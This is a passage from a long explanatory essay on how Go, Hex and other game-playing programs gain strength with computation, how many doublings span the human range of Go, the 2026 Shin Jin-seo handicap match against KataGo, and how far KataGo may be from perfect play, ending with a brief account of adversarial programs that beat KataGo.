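To measure the curve without such changes, researchers have to train many networks with one method and vary only the computation. Jones did this in Hex, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with about 200 training runs. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 versions during training and had each pair on the same board size play 1,024 games. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and give weaker players negative ratings.

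For each amount of training computation, Jones took the best version from any run. The fitted curve for these best versions has three parts. With very little training, the rating stays flat at the level of random play. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation, and it flattens again at perfect play. With C as the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and s as the number of rows on the board, the rising part is

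rating = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430s − 4,400

On the 9-by-9 board, strength rises from about −1,860 after 4 trillion operations to zero after about 16,000 trillion, twelve doublings later. Each extra row multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. The curves from small boards also predicted those for larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added boards to the fit.

The slope is a little over 150 points per doubling, so a version with twice the training wins about 70% of games. Jones's agents gained somewhat more from training than would be predicted by a toy game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest wins, where doubling the draws gains 120 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses the toy game's rate, expressed as 400 points per tenfold increase, as its baseline for a program that only makes more independent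 attempts.

The Hex study has no human players, so we don't know where the human range falls on its curves. But Jones found no spikes, and if the curves have no steep stretch anywhere between random and perfect play, they have none at human level. This reasoning applies only to Hex on small boards.

### Connect Four, Pentago and the frequency of positions

Neumann and Gros repeated the test in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and turn a quarter of the board after each move. They trained each combination of network size and computation six times and rated 1,326 versions for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. In both games, the best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation until play was perfect or nearly perfect.

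Connect Four and Pentago gave almost the same slopes. Strength grew as computation to the power of 0.55, or 66 Elo points per doubling. When training was long enough for network size to be the only limit, strength grew as size to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 105 points per doubling. In Hex, the exponent for computation is about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that they kept the depth of their networks fixed, while Jones varied both depth and width. The straight line appears in each game, but a forecaster can't use the slope from one game to predict another.

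In these two games, the best network size for a given amount of computation grew as computation to the power of about 0.63, and it was best to stop training long before the network had learned all it could. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far smaller than the best size this trend predicts for the computation used to train them. If the trend holds in Go, DeepMind could have got more strength from the same computation by training larger networks for less time.

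In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, the same two researchers tried to explain why the curves are so smooth. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, says that the item at rank n in a list ordered by frequency occurs about 1/n as often as the first. Board positions follow a similar law because games branch. If players move at random and always have seven choices, every game passes through the starting position, one in seven passes through any given position after the first move, and one in 49 through any given position after the second. There are seven positions after the first move and 49 after the second, so a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

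Networks seem to learn common positions first. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' errors in Connect Four grew steadily from common positions to rare ones, even though the rare ones come late in the game and are easier to solve by calculation. Learning in this order could produce steady progress. If the frequency of the nth most common position is exactly proportional to 1/n, the positions ranked 1,001 to 2,000 occur about as often in total as those ranked 2,001 to 4,000. Each time a network doubled the number of positions it can handle, it would therefore cover roughly the same additional share of the positions in its games.

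The two researchers also tested the link by changing how randomly their programs chose moves. This changed how often positions occurred, and the slope of the strength curve changed too. But they have no complete theory that explains how these frequencies determine Elo ratings. Their networks also improved gradually across neighbouring positions, whereas in the theory they borrowed from work on language models, each item is learned all at once.

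In two other games, Checkers and Oware (a game of sowing and capturing seeds), strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline in that game. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most frequent in the training data. The largest Oware network partly forgot what it had learned about the opening, while its play in these easy endings kept improving.

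This failure should not occur in Go, because players add stones throughout the game and most games end with a crowded board that no other game has reached. Earlier researchers had also found that the openings of human Go games follow Zipf's law, with an exponent close to the one in Connect Four and Pentago.

### How much thinking can training replace?

Jones also varied how much the finished Hex programs searched, from one position per move to 512. On the 9-by-9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well while searching about fifteen times fewer positions, for example 10 per move instead of 150. This trade-off ends at one position per move, the minimum.

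This surprised Jones, who had expected a given gain in strength to take much less computation during play than during training. Search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

No one seems to have measured the tradeoff between training and playing computation as carefully in Go, but KataGo's figures suggest a similar relationship. In the later part of the 2020 run, before the learning rate was lowered, doubling the training computation added about 200 rating points. The project estimates that doubling the playing speed adds 150 to 250. The two doublings therefore add roughly the same strength, at least well above human level and with several hundred visits a move.

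Although one doubling of training can replace one doubling of thinking time, the two don't take the same amount of computation. Doubling KataGo's 2019 training would have taken another 1.4 GPU-years, or 44 million GPU-seconds. Letting the program think for two seconds a move instead of one takes one extra GPU-second per move, so the two options use equal computation after 44 million moves, which is nearly 600,000 games. One person preparing for a tournament would therefore use less computation by giving the program more time per move, while a project with thousands of users would do better to train longer.

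### Can the small games stand in for 19-by-19 Go?

Nobody appears to have published a study like Jones's for the full Go board. Jang's *AutoGo* reports that preliminary experiments suggest regular gains from more computation in both training and play, but it gives no fitted curve. Jang's best network won 77% of its games against KataGo's large network of April 2026.

*Datasetv4 Scaling Laws* (2026), an experiment report on Jang's website, compares four networks with between 8 million and 964 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. All four were trained on the same 6.6 million Go positions. They reached almost the same lowest error on positions outside the training set, although the largest had used 67 times as much computation as the smallest. The larger networks memorised the training positions and then got worse. This plateau came from a shortage of data, so it is not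 evidence of a plateau in Go itself. Self-play keeps producing new positions, and KataGo's public run has generated about 800 times as many as the report used. The report also measured prediction error rather than wins, and Neumann and Gros had found prediction error to be a poor guide to playing strength in the games they studied.

Some of the strongest evidence that these curves can be used for forecasting comes from outside board games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings, they gave agents the same levels and counted the higher score as a win. The ratings rose by 73 points per doubling of training computation in Starpilot and 67 in Craftax, and the fitted lines still predicted ratings well with up to a hundred times more computation.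 The average score was much less predictable, because the points these games award don't rise in proportion to learning.

Even in Craftax, where the overall trend was a straight line, the best network size did not always grow with the training budget as expected from that trend. Zheng and colleagues connect this to interference between skills, in which what an agent can already do determines which situations it meets, and so what it learns next. They argue there is no reason to expect a regular curve in every environment.

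The case for a smooth training curve in Go therefore rests on two incomplete kinds of evidence. The experiments on small games are controlled but include no human players. KataGo's 2020 run covers the level of the best humans on the full board, but it is a single run during which the developers changed the network size, the number of GPUs and the learning rate. Its ratings also come mostly from games between related networks, and the developers warn that a 400-point lead on this scale may not produce exactly ten wins for every loss. Such errors could stretch or compress parts of the curve, but they would hide a sharp transition only if they compressed the curve at the level where the transition occurs.

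## How many doublings of computation separate weak human players from the best?

KataGo passed through human level quickly but without a clear jump. A program that improves steadily will do the same if the human range spans few doublings of computation. The number of doublings is the Elo gap between weak and strong human players divided by the Elo gained per doubling. Games between programs can be used to measure the gain per doubling, but the gap has to be estimated from games between people, who measure their strength in grades and handicap stones.

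### How many Elo points make a grade?

The European Go Federation (EGF) has a record of about 1.2 million such games by nearly 55,000 players, according to the European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. According to the European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system*, an average 1 dan has 2,100 points and each grade adds 100, so 1 kyu is 2,000 and 7 dan is 2,700. A gap of 100 points also represents one handicap stone. The same gap means different odds of winning at different levels, so these are not Elo points.

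Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, a code library for rating players, includes the formula that the EGF adopted in April 2021. Converted to Elo points, the distance from a European rating r₁ up to r₂ is

Elo distance = 1,216 × ln((3,300 − r₁) / (3,300 − r₂))

| Grade | European rating | Chance against a player one grade stronger | Elo points to the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 44% | 39 |
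| 10 kyu | 1,100 | 42% | 57 |
| 1 dan | 2,100 | 35% | 106 |
| 5 dan | 2,500 | 28% | 162 |
| 7 dan | 2,700 | 22% | 222 |
| 9 dan | 2,900 | 12% | 350 |

The thirty grades from 30 kyu to 1 dan span about 1,520 Elo points. The next nine, from 1 dan to a notional 10 dan, span 1,690.

A program that gains 100 Elo points with every doubling of computation therefore climbs more than two and a half grades per doubling at 20 kyu, about one at 1 dan and less than a third of one at 9 dan. Its progress measured in stones slows as it approaches the champions, although it gains the same number of Elo points with each doubling.

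Dave de Vos, who posts as gennan, did the statistics for the commission that revised the European rating system. In *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020), he describes estimating the Elo width of each grade by logistic regression on game results. In *Revised European go ratings*, a discussion with Uberdude and Pio2001, he reports finding a similar fit in a paper, apparently from 2001, by Aleš Cieply, who designed the original system. Cieply had fitted the games from 1996 to 2001 with the same constants, 7 and 3,300, that the federation adopted twenty years later.

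Other estimates differ widely. The EGF's *Rating System Commission* (2020) puts a 5 dan's chance of beating a 6 dan at around 20%, which would make the gap between them 241 Elo points instead of 162. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle (2016) collected figures ranging from about 50 Elo points per stone on one Go server to 302 for professionals. The server KGS uses 148 for weaker players and 226 from 2 dan up. The American Go Association uses about 270 at every level, which Labelle considers clearly too much for weak players.

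Errors in ratings make grades look narrower than they are. A critic in the forum discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* gave a hypothetical example in which weaker players win 20% of games across some rating gap, but the two players are really equal in a fifth of those games. In the other games the weaker player wins only 12.5%, so the true gap is 338 Elo points instead of the 241 implied by a 20% win rate. The critic simulated the ordinary fluctuation of ratings and found that it made a negligible difference. Players with badly wrong ratings could still matter, but de Vos pointed out that most games come from people who play often and have settled ratings.

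### Why are the grades wider at the top?

The forum user moha gives a plausible reason in *Strength as error distribution*. The model adds up the points each player loses through mistakes in a game, and whoever loses fewer points wins. Each player's total varies from game to game around an average. One stone is worth about 14 points, twice the komi, so a player one grade stronger loses about 14 fewer points on average.

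How often the stronger player's 14-point advantage decides the game depends on how much the players' totals vary. If both totals have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which is moha's figure for 1 dan, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 16.5 × √2, or about 23 points. The advantage is then 0.6 standard deviations, and the weaker player wins 27% of games. With moha's figure for 9 dan, 9.9 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points. The advantage is then one standard deviation, and the weaker player wins only 16% of games.

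Stronger players should vary less because they make fewer and smaller mistakes. If the standard deviation of the loss on a single move is about equal to the average loss, the standard deviation of the total loss is the average total divided by the square root of the number of moves. That square root is about 12 for 150 moves. By this rule, a 1 dan loses about 200 points a game and a 9 dan about 120. The difference is just under six stones, which agrees fairly well with the eight grades between them.

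The model explains the European win rates but can't confirm them, because moha calculated the standard deviations from an older version of those same rates and partly guessed the one for 9 dan. The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. When moha ran eight of his own games through KataGo, his losses ranged from 222 to 532 points, a far wider spread than the model allows. In one game both players overlooked the same threat to a large group for several moves, which added about 60 points to the loss on each of those moves.

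A stone's value can also be estimated from KataGo's win rates. In the same discussion with moha and Friday9i, de Vos noted that KataGo gave Black a 44% chance of winning on an empty board, and 6.2% if Black passed on the first move. The difference makes a stone worth 430 Elo points at KataGo's level. The European formula gives about 410 for a grade centred on 10 dan. The two figures agree well if that version of KataGo, with a few hundred visits, was about as strong as the best humans. If it was clearly stronger, as its developer argued, the formula makes the top human grades somewhat too wide.

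### Where do the professionals belong?

Professional grades have no fixed value in stones, so comparing them with amateur grades requires a conversion. The EGF provisionally sets professional 1 dan equal to amateur 7 dan and adds 30 rating points for each further grade, which puts professional 9 dan at 2,940. Wedd, on computer-go.info, places professional 1 dan lower, at amateur 6⅓ dan, and professional 9 dan at 2,900. Both conversions assume that professional grades are evenly spaced and reflect how well their holders play now.

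Neither conversion separates the world champion from other 9 dans, because there is no higher professional grade. gennan puts a world champion at about 10 dan on the European scale, or 3,000 points, and a top European at about 8 dan. Elsewhere he puts the best human at 3,050. The Elo distance from amateur 1 dan depends heavily on this choice:

- 2,900 points (Wedd's professional 9 dan): 1,340 Elo points
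- 2,940 points (the EGF's professional 9 dan): 1,460
- 3,000 points (de Vos's world champion): 1,690
- 3,050 points (his higher placement): 1,910

An error in the champion's grade affects the gap much more than an error in the 1 dan's. Moving the champion up by half a grade adds about 220 Elo points, while moving the 1 dan down by half a grade adds about 50. However, the meaning of "1 dan" varies. When the EGF changed its rating formula, players around 1 dan rose by a little less than one grade, according to the announcement that gennan reposted. Japanese amateur grades are weaker still.

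De Vos also converted European ratings to the Elo scale of the AlphaGo papers, using a somewhat different formula. On that scale, an amateur 1 dan is rated 1,800 and the best human 3,750, a difference of 1,950 points. A reasonable estimate of the gap is therefore 1,690 Elo points, with a low value of 1,460 and a high value of 1,950.

### The range in doublings

The table divides these distances by three doubling gains. The figure in brackets is the corresponding multiple of computation.

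| Doubling gain | Low estimate (1,460 points) | Middle estimate (1,690 points) | High estimate (1,950 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 doublings (21 million) | 28 doublings (300 million) | 33 doublings (6 billion) |
| 100 | 15 doublings (25,000) | 17 doublings (120,000) | 20 doublings (740,000) |
| 200 | 7 doublings (160) | 8 doublings (350) | 10 doublings (860) |

The answer depends far more on how many Elo points a program gains per doubling of computation than on the exact Elo distance between good amateurs and champions. At 60 points per doubling, which MoGo still gained at its longest searches, a program of good amateur strength needs 300 million times the computation to reach the champions. At 200 points, which is typical of KataGo, it needs 350 times, which its owner can get by renting a cluster for an afternoon. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 1,000 points, more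 than half of the middle estimate of the distance.

These multiples are probably too low for games against people, because gains measured between related programs tend to shrink against unfamiliar opponents. If each doubling adds 100 points against people instead of 200, covering the range takes 17 doublings instead of 8.

Starting from a 30 kyu beginner instead of a 1 dan almost doubles the distance to the best players, to about 3,210 Elo points. Covering that distance takes about 16 doublings of computation if each adds 200 points, or 32 if each adds 100. This estimate is less certain than the one for a 1 dan because European ratings stopped at 20 kyu until 2021, so the formula for the lowest grades is based on little data.

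The range is even narrower when measured in training computation. KataGo's 2020 run gained about 400 Elo points per doubling over most of the ratings where the best humans might fall. At that rate, going from 1 dan to champion takes about four doublings, or roughly twenty times the training computation.

### Crazy Stone on a phone and on a computer

One small test measured both a program's grade and how much it gained from a doubling of computation, within the human range of strength. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos ran Crazy Stone Deep Learning, a version of Crazy Stone that used a neural network, on a phone and on a computer 10 to 12 times as fast. On each device, he played the program with ten seconds a move against itself with five seconds a move.

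| Device | Estimated grade | Wins with double the time | Doubling gain | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 3 dan | 58 of 80 | 168 | 85 to 255 |
| Computer | 6 dan | 56 of 80 | 147 | 65 to 230 |

The computer's speed advantage is 3.3 to 3.6 doublings, which should add roughly 490 to 600 Elo points at the measured gains per doubling. The gap between 3 dan and 6 dan is 434 points by the current European formula and about 615 by the older one, which Laskos used. The predicted gain falls between these two figures, so the grades are consistent with the measured gains.

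The test also gives an estimate of the human range without using a figure for the strength gained per doubling. Under the current formula, the distance from 1 dan to 10 dan is 3.9 times the distance from 3 dan to 6 dan. If 3.5 doublings cover the shorter distance, the longer one takes about 13.6 doublings, or about 12,000 times the computation. The older formula gives 11 doublings, or about 2,000 times the computation. Both estimates assume that the program keeps gaining strength at the same rate above 6 dan.

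However, the grades are only Laskos's estimates. If each is off by half a grade, the answer could be anywhere from 10 to 20 doublings. The drop in the gain per doubling from 168 to 147 points means very little, because a 21-point difference is well within the error of two 80-game matches.

Laskos converted the gains to grades and got 0.87 of a grade per doubling on the phone and 0.63 on the computer. The gain falls mostly because the grades get wider. He expected it to fall to perhaps 0.3 of a stone for strong professionals. In the forum discussion with moha, Friday9i later measured how many points KataGo could give a copy of itself with a quarter of its visits. With 1,280 visits against 320, it could give 12 points, or a little over 0.4 of a stone per doubling.

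### Why did it take thirty years?

Go programs took longer to cross the human range than its size of 8 to 17 doublings might suggest. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020), an AI Impacts page, finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. The first Go program dates from 1968. By 1987 programs played better than human beginners, though that date is based on informed guesses, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and had no ratings.

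Grace puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games don't prove that AlphaGo was better overall. But a new version that DeepMind revealed that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie, so it would have been stronger than Ke Jie even if the earlier version could beat him only a little more than 11% of the time.

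In her 2015 essay, Grace used such records to argue that machines generally cross the human range slowly. She cited four decades for chess programs and about two for backgammon, and said translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. She conceded that, although the games use different algorithms, the underlying problems are so similar that all of the games could easily be exceptions. Still, she saw no clear reason for a more general system to cross the human range faster. If it combined many skills that each crossed that range slowly and at different times, its overall performance would rise slowly too.

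But a record of progress by year also reflects how fast programmers obtained more computation and better methods. If hardware doubles in speed every two years and each doubling adds 100 Elo points, thirty years add 1,500 points, less than half the distance from 30 kyu to the champion. The whole distance would take 64 years. Programs covered it faster than they would have with ordinary chips and a constant gain per doubling.

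The pace was also very uneven, because handwritten programs gained little from faster processors. Wedd adds that amateurs wrote most of the early programs and the number of full-time programmers began to grow only around 1990. By his conversion, MoGo was at about 1 kyu when it beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie less than nine years later. The climb from 1 kyu to that win covered more Elo points than the climb from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, which had taken at least two decades.

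Nine years of ordinary hardware growth come to four or five doublings, or about 450 points at 100 points per doubling. The rest of the gain came from neural networks and much larger machines. Within one project, DeepMind went from one GPU to 280, which is eight doublings and would take 16 years at the ordinary pace. The thirty-year record is therefore good evidence that Go programs didn't leap from beginner to champion as soon as they could play at all, but we can infer little from it about how long that improvement takes once a scalable method exists and someone is willing to pay for the computation.

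Grace raised part of this objection herself, writing that progress in chess and Go might have come mostly from hardware, while better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. The method used for general AI might also gain more from each doubling of computation. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware. At 300 points per doubling, a range of 1,690 points takes fewer than six doublings. But the estimate extrapolates from a weak correlation among ordinary people to a brain seven standard deviations above the average size.

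### Human strength depends on the clock

People also play better with more time, so where they fall on a program's strength curve depends on the time limit. A program with fixed computation that is evenly matched with a professional in one-hour games would probably win most blitz games against them and lose most games with several hours per player. The EGF rates only games with at least about half an hour per player, because the results of faster games are less consistent. It gives full weight to tournaments with about 75 minutes per player and half weight to the fastest class it accepts.

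The range may also be wider in slower games. A player in gennan's discussion of the new ratings observed that at high dan levels, favourites win more reliably with 90 minutes or more than in ordinary one-hour tournaments. If so, the same two players are further apart in Elo points in a slow game, and a program needs more doublings to get from the weaker player's level to the stronger player's.

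## How far above the best humans does the curve run before it flattens?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Son (2026), in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind. Shin then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

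Those two wins are hard to reconcile with KataGo's rating. FAR AI estimated KataGo's 2022 network at 5,124 on the human scale with 4,096 visits a move. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations within its time limit in Seoul. If those were visits, and each doubling of visits beyond 4,096 added 100 to 200 points, the 2022 network would have a rating of about 5,400 to 5,650. A human at the record rating of 3,877 would win fewer than one even game in 5,000 against it.

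### The match in Seoul

Two handicap stones count as one and a half, and White kept only half a point of komi. The Korea Times puts the head start at 18.5 points.

Shin had five hours a game plus a single overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수*. The organisers also stopped it from computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News (2026), *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. The second game lasted about 4 hours 50 minutes, so Shin's turns averaged at least 100 seconds. Computing during them could have given KataGo up to six times as much search, or 2.6 doublings, though it would have wasted some of that on replies Shin didn't play.

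The Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in an interview after the match that KataGo had also played without its handicap mode (Lantz (2026), in *go lives*). In the training games for this mode, one side searched more than the other and learned to choose moves that a weaker opponent would handle badly. Wu, KataGo's author, wrote in the 2020 forum discussion with moha and Friday9i that this training had added about 250 Elo points in handicap games against test opponents. De Vos estimated in the same discussion that one point on the board is worth about 100 Elo points at the level of the strongest programs, so the mode might be worth two or three points.

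Most people had expected Shin to lose. He gave himself about a 10% chance of beating KataGo, according to Chosun Ilbo. Some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones, and many experts said a single win would be a success. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported after the second game that professionals had sometimes lost to KataGo with a handicap of three or four stones. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute per move.

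At a press conference three days before the first game, Shin was more hopeful. He put his chance of winning at less than 10% if the game became a fight, but 60 to 70% if it reached the endgame, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. Shin had lost every practice game at two stones before the invitation came, and began winning some while preparing. He chose two stones because he thought three would make him the favourite.

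Three games are too few to estimate Shin's odds precisely. He won two, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning a game. If his true chance were 10% per game, he would win at least two games in about 3% of such matches. This would rise to 10% of matches if his chance were 20%, and to half if it were 50%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the six-stone forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether Shin is the favourite with two stones. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap.

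The margins give a little more information. Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead and lost about 47 points from that position in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third. The average loss is 23 points, or 1.6 stones at 14 points per stone. But the first game accounts for most of that average, and much of its margin built up after Shin had lost the decisive fight. Morse thinks Shin gave up some points on purpose in the third game to keep the position simple.

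The time limit probably helped Shin as well. In April 2026, an event called BlueSpot matched anonymous professionals against another program, with five minutes each plus three overtime periods of 30 seconds. According to the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), the professionals lost their one game at three stones (on time), won their one game at four, won one of three at five and won both at six. One commenter elsewhere questioned how well the professionals had played. Still, a player who needs five stones in a blitz game may need far fewer with five hours to play.

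### Why 1,500 Elo points can be two stones

A handicap stone is worth more Elo points between stronger players, because their results vary less. moha estimated that variation from KataGo's win rates. With a komi of 6.5 points, KataGo gave Black a 48.5% chance of winning, and moving the komi by two points changed this by about 12.5 percentage points. In moha's model, this implies that the total number of points each player loses through mistakes has a standard deviation of about 4.4, compared with 16.5 for an amateur 1 dan.

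Shin's head start of 18.5 points is worth about 230 Elo points between two 1 dans and about 1,100 between two copies of KataGo. Between the 1 dans, the difference in their totals has a standard deviation of 23 points, so the side with the head start wins 79% of games. Between the copies of KataGo, the standard deviation is only 6.3 points, so the head start is almost three standard deviations and wins 99.8% of games. The win rate displayed before the third game in Seoul was 99%, which corresponds to 800 Elo points.

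De Vos had built this effect into a conversion between the Elo scale of the AlphaGo papers and European ratings, on which a stone is always 100 points. With r as the European rating, it is

Elo rating = 34,744 / (3,400 − r)^0.3 − 2,250

The table starts from the best human, whom de Vos placed at 3,050 on the European scale.

| Stones above the best human | Elo rating | Elo points needed for the last stone |
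|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,740 | |
| 1 | 4,380 | 640 |
| 2 | 5,480 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 8,490 | 3,010 |

A rating of 5,400 to 5,650 is about two stones above the best human, only half a stone more than the handicap Shin received. De Vos reached much the same conclusion six years before the match. AlphaGo Lee was nearly 1,500 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Zero and would win perhaps one even game in 10,000 against it. De Vos thought it might still win a decent share of games with three stones if White kept the komi, which is a head start of two full stones. He added that the same might be true of the best humans, such as Shin Jin-seo.

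The formula's weak point is the constant 3,400, de Vos's guess for perfect play. With that constant, the formula can't place any program more than three and a half stones above the best human, however high its rating. De Vos based the guess partly on a few handicap games between KataGo and a Korean 1-dan professional and partly on an estimate by Friday9i. Wu objected that KataGo was already much stronger than de Vos assumed. De Vos replied that his figure for KataGo was for about 1,000 visits a move, whereas AlphaGo Master, the version that won 60 online games in a row, had probably used about a million.

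The Elo gap may be too large, because ratings from games between related programs exaggerate differences. The KataGo project's own scale is an extreme case. In the forum thread *Article* (2026), Eelco de Groot gives the newest network a provisional rating of 14,156. A small six-block network has about 7,100 on the same scale. Taken literally, the difference means that the small network would win less than one game in 10^17. Nobody can test this directly. The difference is the sum of many smaller gaps between intermediate networks, including any exaggeration in each gap.

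### How many stones would a perfect player give?

Professionals were guessing how far they were from perfect play long before programs could help estimate it. A user in the BlueSpot thread recalls a saying attributed to Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century. In it, he says that against God he would be unsure of the result with a two-stone handicap, fairly sure of winning with three stones, and ready to bet his life on the game with four. Another user remembers professionals claiming that they would always win with three or four.

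Shin's result against KataGo looks much like Go Seigen's guess for a two-stone game against God. KataGo may be close to perfect, Go Seigen may have been too optimistic, or Shin may be stronger than Go Seigen was.

Morse believes the first of these. He is fairly confident that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than the komi against it. His main reason is that the best programs can barely beat each other. They gain much more from human mistakes. Even at Shin's level, where a one-point mistake is almost severe, slips of a tenth of a point are common, and programs win mostly because the human's many small losses add up.

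Close games between programs are weak evidence, though, because if both programs misjudge a position in the same way, neither one's evaluation will show the mistake. In 2020 the forum users estimated a much larger gap to perfect play. Friday9i put perfect play about 3.5 stones above KataGo. moha used the same rule that put a 1 dan's losses at about 200 points a game, and estimated that KataGo lost a little over 50 points, or 3.8 stones. KataGo has improved since then, and moha's figure was for only a few hundred visits a move, so both estimates could have been right at the time and Morse could be right now. moha warned that such simple models can easily go wrong near perfect play.

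Friday9i found that KataGo with 1,280 visits could give 12 points to a copy with 320 visits, so the copy must have been 12 or more points from perfect play, at least in games against KataGo.

The amount of extra search needed to close the gap is even less certain. De Vos supposed that each doubling beyond 1,000 visits adds one point on the board. Covering 3.5 stones would then take about 10^15 visits, or 50,000 years per move on an ordinary computer of 2020. Friday9i's test implies six points per doubling, and at that rate about 300,000 visits would be enough. The gain per doubling has to shrink as play approaches perfection, so 300,000 is surely too low, but nothing in the discussion rules out most of the range between the two estimates.

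A perfect player might also be bad at giving handicaps. When White is 18 points behind, many moves may be equally perfect. A player who wants to catch up has to pick moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly, even if they lose a point. KataGo's second move in the first game may have been such a move. Shin estimated that it lost about a point, but said it made a month of preparation useless.

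### Endgames with known answers

Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game, but it is possible in some endgames. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used positions in which safe stones divide the rest of the board into small separate areas, so an exact solver can work out each area separately and combine the results. Their hardest set was 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go endgames, all with White to play and win by half a point. They often have only one or two winning moves.

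They tested a strong KataGo network and the small six-block one, and counted how often each chose a winning move.

| Network | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Six-block | 40% | 44% |
| Strong | 58% | 74% |

They then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The small network improved steadily and reached about 60%, but the strong network improved at first and then got worse.

In one problem with a single winning move, the strong network's search was almost entirely focused on a losing move after 25,600 visits, and it still hadn't found the winning one after more than 200,000. In another, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimated win rates for the two moves were nearly the same, so extra search did little to separate them. The Monte Carlo programs stopped improving in capturing races for a similar reason, though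 their shared error was in the playouts and here it is in the network's evaluations.

KataGo did much better in easier positions. In 126 positions from perfectly played endings, it chose a winning move 98% of the time with 100 visits. When it used 500 visits a move to play such endings out against the exact solver, it kept the win in 90.8% of games.

These failures prove that KataGo doesn't play perfectly, even late in the game, where exact calculation is easiest. It probably loses very little on the board through these mistakes. Husna and Müller found that KataGo often preferred a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move, and in their problems every such mistake decides the game. The strong network was also rated about 670 points below the newest one on the project's scale. Endgame errors of this size are compatible with Morse's estimate of the total distance, but they don't show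 how much KataGo loses in openings and large fights.

### What small boards can tell us

Programs have computed perfect play for the entire game on very small boards. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (Van der Werf and Winands, 2009) solved most boards with up to 30 intersections. On 5 by 5, Black wins the whole board. On 5 by 6, Black wins by only 4 points, and proving that Black could get at least 4 took four and a half days. Van der Werf and Winands expected 6 by 6 to take their program a few years on the hardware of the time, and warned that this estimate could be too low by a factor of 100. The full 19 by 19 board has ten times as many intersections as 6 by 6.

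They also compared their results with solutions that human analysts had published:

| Board | Black's winning margin, human analysis | Black's winning margin, computed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 7 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 by 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 by 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 by 6 | 0 or 2 | 4 |

On 3 by 7, a board with 21 intersections, the program found the 5-point win when it looked 23 moves ahead. Looking further gained nothing until it looked 39 moves ahead and found a way to capture everything. The human analysts had stopped on a stretch like this, where more search adds nothing. Such a stretch is therefore poor evidence of perfect play.

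The 9-by-9 board is too large to solve this way, but KataGo has built huge opening books for it. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition with about 70% more data than the last. The great majority of lines rated as draws in the older book remained draws, and the announcement's author knew of no major opening that the extra analysis had refuted. The evaluations of most bad moves shifted closer to a certain loss. Many evaluations deeper in the book changed a lot, and some flipped from winning to losing.

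That is how a book should behave if its main lines are close to perfect play, but KataGo produced both editions and could have repeated its own errors. There is nothing comparable for the full board, where the program has far more room to be wrong. So play on 9 by 9 may already be close to perfect, while for 19 by 19 we have only the rough estimates in stones. Jones saw the curve in Hex flatten exactly at perfect play, but an exact solver was available there to confirm it.

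### Weak players who can beat KataGo

All these estimates treat strength as a single number, but some of KataGo's losses don't fit that assumption. The clearest examples are its losses to the adversarial programs that Wang and colleagues trained to beat it. FAR AI's project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one of these programs won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits a move.

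The adversary's main method, the cyclic attack, starts with a small group in the middle of the board. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses a huge number of stones at once.

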